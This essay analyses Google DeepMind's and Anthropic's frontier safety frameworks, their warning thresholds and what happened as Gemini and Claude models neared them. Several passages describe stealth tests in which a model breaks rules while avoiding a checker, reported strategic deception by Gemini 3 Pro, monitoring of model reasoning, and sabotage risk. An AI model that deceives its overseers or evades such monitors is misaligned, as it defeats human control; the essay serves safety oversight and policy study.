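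In February, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro but remained below the CCL. It no longer said how many challenges the model had solved in either set. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticized the card for giving only a quick summary of the safety tests, with no details. Google had now reported for four models in a row that the model reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. In the next full report, Google could not rule out that the CCL had been reached. Readers could not have told from the earlier results that the models were getting close to it.

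### No notice for biological and related weapons

The CBRN alert gave no advance notice that a model might have reached the CCL. In May 2025, Google wrote that its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro made it confident that models developed before the next regular round of tests were unlikely to reach any CCL outside cybersecurity. Twelve weeks later, on 1 August, it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which works on several hypotheses in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the CBRN alert threshold and that the company could not rule out that it had reached the CCL.

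The May prediction was correct, because Google later concluded that Deep Think was below the CCL. But a developer has to choose safeguards with the information it has at release. When Deep Think was released, Google had to act as though the model might be at the CCL, and no earlier model had triggered an alert.

Deep Think was a large improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google ran a full assessment instead of waiting for the next regular one. It also changed its method, bringing in 15 experts, eight internal and seven external, to work through what an attacker with few resources would need at each stage. They estimated how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The two main reasons for the alert were the model's general capabilities and the experts' view that it gave substantial help with some stages, compared with searching the web. Google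 had not reported such an exercise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it had run one in the spring, the alert might have come then, so the lack of notice may be partly due to inadequate testing.

Google nonetheless had safeguards ready at launch. They included measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers, automated monitoring with human review, and the closure of abusive accounts. Google's internal safety council reviewed a safety case based on these measures before release. Google called the deployment measures "planned", and its security already met RAND's level 2, which the framework required for this CCL. Google reported the alert on the day of release and could hardly have built all of this in response, so it must have started preparing before any warning.

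That would be harder to repeat in AI research, where Google recommends security level 3 or 4. A company that received an AI research alert and a "cannot rule out" verdict on the same day would need much stronger protection against theft than Google needed for Deep Think.

### How the CBRN alert disappeared

Google DeepMind (2025) published version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025, less than two months after the Deep Think release. The company said the new version drew on lessons from using the earlier ones. In November it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold under the updated framework.

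The weapons CCL had changed in two ways. The old version covered help that substantially increased the ability of an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. The new version is broader because it covers attackers with low to medium resources. But it also requires that the help lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale, so Google must now consider how likely an attack is to happen and succeed, as well as what the model knows. This requirement probably raised the level, though Google did not publish enough to show by how much.

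Gemini 3 Pro was not obviously less knowledgeable than Deep Think. It did notably better on a test about cloning DNA and showed no statistically significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found that it did little more than save them time, because its answers lacked detail and seldom went beyond what is on the web. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, which compared novices who used AI models in a real laboratory with novices who had only the internet. The trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than Gemini 3 Pro, but it measured practical success much more directly than a written test can.

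There was therefore a serious case that the old threshold had been too low. Google could have made that case easier to check by also assessing Gemini 3 Pro against the old threshold. If the model had exceeded it, readers would know that the new definition had removed the alert, and if not, that better evidence had. They can't tell which from what Google published.

The change made little immediate difference to users, because Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution after the alert ended. Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's answers as "accurate and occasionally actionable". In February 2026 it described those of Gemini 3.1 Pro as "highly accurate and actionable" but lacking detail and novelty at critical stages, and the safeguards were still in place. A revision would do more damage if it removed an alert before the company had built any safeguards, since nobody would then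 have a reason to start building them.

When Google ran harder cyber tests, the alert stayed in place and Google learned a little more about how far the model was from the CCL. In the CBRN case, Google revised the threshold, which cancelled the alert.

### No published alert for AI research

On RE-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73 and Deep Think 0.96. Later, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. All four scored below the alert threshold. A score of 1 matches a human-written solution, but Google noted that the best human experts do better than that, which helps explain why it would set the threshold above 1.

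The average rose by 0.54 in about eleven months, or roughly 0.05 a month. If that pace continued from February 2026, a model would reach a threshold of 1.5 around July 2026 and a threshold of 2 around May 2027. These estimates are rough because the scores come from slightly different set-ups, but the date depends heavily on the threshold, which Google has not published.

Google's statements that its models had not reached the CCL for accelerating AI research became more definite while the scores rose. Its answer was "likely no" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, and "no" for Gemini 3 Pro. The new definition made "no" an easier answer to give because it no longer covered models that merely could accelerate progress.

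For Argon, Google found some automated components but no significant end-to-end acceleration. That puts Argon below the acceleration CCL and, since people were still involved in the work, presumably below the automation CCL too. It is unclear from this whether Argon had reached the alert threshold. Partial automation with people still involved is what one would expect of a model between the alert threshold and the CCL, but a model below both could also show it.

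No warning time exists for AI research yet, and the other two domains are a poor basis for predicting one, because the warning time was more than 17 months in one and zero in the other.

### The stealth level and Argon

Google tests stealth by giving a model a goal it can reach only by avoiding detection. In one task, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks on it and penalises violations. In one test of situational awareness, the model can finish a long piece of writing only if it notices that its settings limit its output length and changes them.

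Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of 11 awareness challenges, and Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro solved three each. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently. It remained below the alert threshold because its performance on the other challenges was inconsistent and its stealth had hardly improved. Eight months later, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the stealth TCL.

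Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation. Google can no longer make that argument for Argon with the same confidence, so it has to rely more on detecting bad behaviour and on evidence about the model's aims.

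In response, Google DeepMind is deploying systems that monitor Argon's written reasoning and actions and stop it when necessary. It is also isolating and sealing its test environments before high-risk training or evaluations begin. The October report contains an overall assessment of loss-of-control risk, as version 3.1 requires for a model at this level.

Google may have started the monitoring sooner because of the verdict, but had planned it long before. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google described reading a model's reasoning as a central part of its approach to misalignment. It checked whether this was possible and found that 99.98% of the transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. These figures show that people could follow the reasoning, but they don't show that a model trying to hide something would reveal it there.

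There was no alert before the verdict, because stealth had been a TCL since April 2026 and TCLs have no alert thresholds. The February labels listed nearly the same level as a CCL, so if Google had assessed Argon under them, the result might have been "cannot rule out being at the CCL".

Google's older lists also had a second level, for a model that might undermine human control even while people monitored its outputs. None of the five CCLs in version 3.1 covers this danger. Such a level would be very important for Argon's successors, because Google's main response to the present level is monitoring.

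The stealth verdict may also affect AI research sooner than the research alert does. Google treats a CCL as reached when it cannot rule it out. If it does the same with TCLs, its rules require approval before it uses Argon to automate AI research, regardless of the model's scores on research tasks.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

On 28 October, fifteen days after the Argon safety findings, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Google's next model as its strongest, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. The model became generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its safety summaries, had an entry for Argon from 13 October and another entry from 5 November, but none for Carbon in between. Google therefore announced Carbon without a published card, and there is no known alert,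 CCL or TCL verdict for it in any domain.

Google can hardly rule out that Carbon has reached the cyber CCL, since it could not do so for Argon and Carbon scored higher on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test (54.8% against 42.0%). Argon's AI research findings may not hold for Carbon, because a more capable model may automate components that Argon could not. Carbon scored 61.2% on FrontierSWE 2, a programming test, compared with Argon's 55.0%.

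Google calls Carbon its "next frontier model", which suggests that Google's rules required a full assessment before release rather than just the lighter check for later versions of an existing model. Google has since introduced two more models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

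## What happened when Claude models passed the checkpoint

Anthropic published test scores for its autonomy checkpoint, but it is hard to establish when a model passed it. The checkpoint was in force from October 2024 to February 2026, and the policy called for a public update on security progress once a model reached it. As of May 2026, Anthropic's public log of developments under the policy had no entry announcing that a model had reached the checkpoint. Anthropic may have considered its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) a sufficient update.

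### One pass and one fail

Anthropic used two tests for the checkpoint. One was a set of 42 bug reports from public Python projects, each estimated to take an engineer more than an hour to fix. The model wrote a fix, and automatic tests checked it. In the other test, designed by METR, the model wrote an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. An attempt succeeded if the result scored at least 80% for accuracy. Returning the file unchanged would score about 67%.

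| Test | Pass mark | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports fixed, average out of 42 | More than 21 | 9.65 | 15.4 | 16.6 |
| Successful attempts at removing duplicates | 20% | 13% (4 of 30) | 28% (8 of 29) | 33% (15 of 46) |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed both tests, though Anthropic described its score on the second as close to the threshold. Its true success rate may have been closer than the score suggests, because the test had only 30 attempts. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed four times or fewer about a quarter of the time.

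Three months later, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 passed the duplicates test and failed the other. Anthropic reported both results but did not say whether passing only one test meant that a model had reached the checkpoint. It also said that the duplicates test was saturated and could no longer be used to rule anything out, which left one usable checkpoint test.

Anthropic left the number out of its policy but gave it in the system cards, where a model had to "reliably" complete a majority of the tasks that would take an entry-level Anthropic engineer 2 to 8 hours. Whether later models met this standard depends on the meaning of "reliably". METR put the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5.3 hours, in the middle of the checkpoint's range. It put that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, well above the range. But at 80% success, the horizon of Opus 4.6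 was only about 70 minutes, below the range. If 50% success counts as reliable, Claude models passed the checkpoint between November 2025 and February 2026, but Anthropic removed the checkpoint before they reached it if the standard is 80%.

### What Anthropic did and the reasons it gave

Anthropic took several steps that the checkpoint could have prompted, but it gave other reasons for each of them.

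| Date | Step | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Direct tests for AI R&D-4, including a staff survey | To measure that threshold |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 | It could not rule out serious help with weapons |
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage risk | Practice for possible future duties under the policy |
| February 2026 | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | AI R&D-4 had become hard to rule out |
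| February 2026 | New policy without the checkpoint | No developer can keep overall risk low alone, and tests are hard to specify in advance |

The policy required the first step at the checkpoint, but Anthropic had started it early. It had already run some of the harder research tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was far from passing them, because the results could show the trend even before a model passed.

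The checkpoint was meant as a deadline for ASL-3 security, but Anthropic met that standard in May 2025 for a different reason. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons could not rule out that Opus 4 would help attackers enough to require ASL-3. The company concluded that the model did not pose the autonomy risks it was concerned about.

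Sonnet 4 passed the same checkpoint test as Opus 4 and fixed only about one fewer bug on average, but Anthropic released it under the weaker ASL-2 standard. If Anthropic had based that decision on the autonomy results, it would probably have given both models the same protection.

The warning that helped Anthropic prepare also came from biology. In the February card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company wrote that there was "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. It had already made significant progress on them, and it sped up work on classifiers that detect misuse. The warning gave the company three months' public notice, and it was based on a forecast rather than a defined warning level. Anthropic therefore met the checkpoint's security goal before anyone could tell whether the checkpoint alone would have prompted it to act.

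The sabotage reports came closest to addressing the danger that the checkpoint was meant to flag. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible chance that deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They also noted that the policy had so far come into force mainly against misuse by people, which fits the history of ASL-3. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the argument covered Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and was also presented as holding for future models within a specified scope. Stating such a scope in advance creates a kind of warning level, since a model outside it needs a new argument.

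### How judgement replaced the tests

With the checkpoint in doubt, Anthropic had to show directly that Opus 4 was below AI R&D-4, the level at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The test results were mixed. In its best run, Opus 4 made a piece of performance-critical code about 73 times as fast, compared with about 16 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it did not reach the threshold on the hardest version of the task. On a task of training a four-legged robot to move, one run scored 1.25, the first score above that task's threshold, while the previous model had scored 0.08. But on a newer suite of research tasks, Opus 4 did worse than its predecessor.

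Anthropic resolved the conflict partly by surveying researchers, who all agreed that Opus 4 could not do an entry-level researcher's work unaided. They were probably right, since the model also failed on most of the bug reports, which require far less than a researcher's job.

By Opus 4.5, six months later, this support had weakened. Anthropic's research tests were close to saturation, and heavy users of the model estimated that it multiplied their productivity by a median of about two and a mean of over three. People tend to overestimate such gains, and even accurate estimates would not have shown whether the model had reached AI R&D-4, which concerned replacing researchers rather than speeding them up.

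Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and again in February 2026, when it said that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming difficult. It promised sabotage reports for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This rule was easier to apply than the checkpoint, because comparing a new model with an older one takes less judgement than comparing it with an imagined employee.

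In Anthropic's position, Google DeepMind would probably have given Opus 4.6 a "cannot rule out" verdict. A similar verdict would have required little more of Anthropic, since it already had ASL-3 security and a report close to the affirmative case. Instead, Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold and took most of the precautions anyway, without establishing that doubt about a threshold obliges it to act. That precedent would have mattered more at the next level, where the safeguards were much harder to build.

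Outside reviewers had some influence on the sabotage report. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version dated 11 February. It received a revised version on 3 March and expected the public version to be similar to that one.

METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's February risk report, the first under the new policy. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. In its May review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The staff survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poor framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The most serious flaw for an early warning was that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

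METR nonetheless agreed with the conclusion, because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests indicated that the model could not do research independently in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Such tests can be run before release, but a lack of public reports is evidence only after people have used the model for a while. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had already introduced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

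### From early signs to a threshold met

From spring 2026, Anthropic assessed new models by asking how they changed its latest risk report. In April, it organised the autonomy section of the Mythos Preview card this way, while still running task-based tests.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than its best released one. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without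 AI.

Later figures moved closer to the threshold. Mowshowitz notes that the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR published its estimate that the pace had roughly doubled, and five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met.

Zinner points out that this declaration is compatible with Anthropic's verdict that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, because the verdict covers only that model, while the declaration is about where the company's research is heading. A company that tests models one at a time could therefore find that none of them meets the threshold, even though its research as a whole has crossed it.

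Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The essay also explains why staff can feel a large speed-up long before overall progress doubles:

1. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
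2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the researchers' output alone speeds up the discoveries only by √2, or about 1.4 times.
3. To make the discoveries two to three times as fast, researchers' output must therefore rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
4. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more, perhaps ten times by now.

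Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which fits this estimate surprisingly well. The model behind the estimate is very simple, and Cotra stresses that the figure could be much higher or lower, but it helps interpret the earlier survey. If every researcher's output had doubled, as heavy users of Opus 4.5 estimated theirs had, algorithms would have improved 1.4 times as fast. Based on Anthropic's breakdown of past growth, overall progress would then have been only about 25% faster. The company was probably right that it was not close to doubling the pace of progress in November 2025, and a survey showing a twofold gain in researchers' output could have served as an early warning of such a doubling.

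### Risk reports or a fixed alarm

Anthropic argues for its new approach on the grounds that a model's danger depends on what the model tends to do, who can use it and how well the safeguards work, as well as on its capability level. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months that weighs all of these factors, including for internal models that do large-scale research on their own. Anthropic also argues that it cannot say in detail today which tests will show that a future model has crossed a threshold. The duplicates test supports this argument, since it lasted only one generation of models after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

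Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much such a document can cover. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than it believes or if their abilities change suddenly with scale. In the same report, Anthropic raised its risk estimate because of security incidents, a change that no checkpoint score could have prompted.

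The case against the change is that Anthropic removed a fixed checkpoint around the time its models reached it, and replaced it with a risk report whose conclusions the company writes itself. A checkpoint that requires action restricts a company even when its staff feel confident, while a risk report records how confident they are. Anthropic concedes part of this in its policy, noting that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times accepts versions of his objections in the August report without changing its conclusions.

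Removing the checkpoint did harm mainly by leaving no warning level between ordinary models and a doubling of AI progress. Losing its three duties mattered little by then, because Anthropic had met its security goal and was already testing for the higher threshold, so only the public update remained. The August report served as an informal warning, describing a significant acceleration, though less than a doubling, about three months before Anthropic declared the threshold met. If a lower level had existed at, say, a 1.5-fold speed-up, the same finding might have obliged the company to start specific safeguards. Instead, Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. The warning may also have come too late, since METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

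Reports, like tests, come at intervals. Anthropic can update its assessment when it introduces an important new model, but outside reviewers need longer. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared in October and November. The second assessed the models up to mid-July, more than three months before either review appeared.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, gives the strongest reason to doubt that risk reports can replace an early-warning level. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods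 would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions when the company reviewed their work. Outsiders learn more when a company publishes such criticism than they would from a pass mark.

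If the models are safe mainly because their capabilities are still limited, Anthropic needs to know when that will change. The less it can rely on its monitoring and alignment tests, the more it needs a good measure of capability. According to the policy, once research is automated, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and could manipulate the evidence. The August report already includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment.

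More detailed reports would help only if outsiders could read the important parts. Anthropic told METR that its redactions to the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a fair reason to withhold details of training methods, but it often applies most strongly to the evidence most relevant to automated research. A published warning level could avoid some of this conflict, because a company can disclose that a model has reached the level without explaining how it built the model.

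### A delay that no threshold required

Anthropic's clearest act of restraint came after it had removed the checkpoint. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

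The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic declared the research threshold met, but its policy doesn't require a pause at that threshold. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. It has now used that freedom, which is evidence that a company may slow down even when no rule forces it to. OpenAI's pauses in August, by contrast, followed a security incident and a Critical rating.

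The delay is short compared with the time that safeguards take. If all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would gain about 0.4 doublings at the current pace, while a year of testing and preparation would use up 3.3. Progress has not stopped, because smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Staff can still use the six weeks to strengthen security before a more capable model exists. But Anthropic chose the length itself, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether the work is finished in January.

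Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, whatever the model's test scores. The wait is just long enough to measure the model's time horizon before the model starts helping to build the next one.
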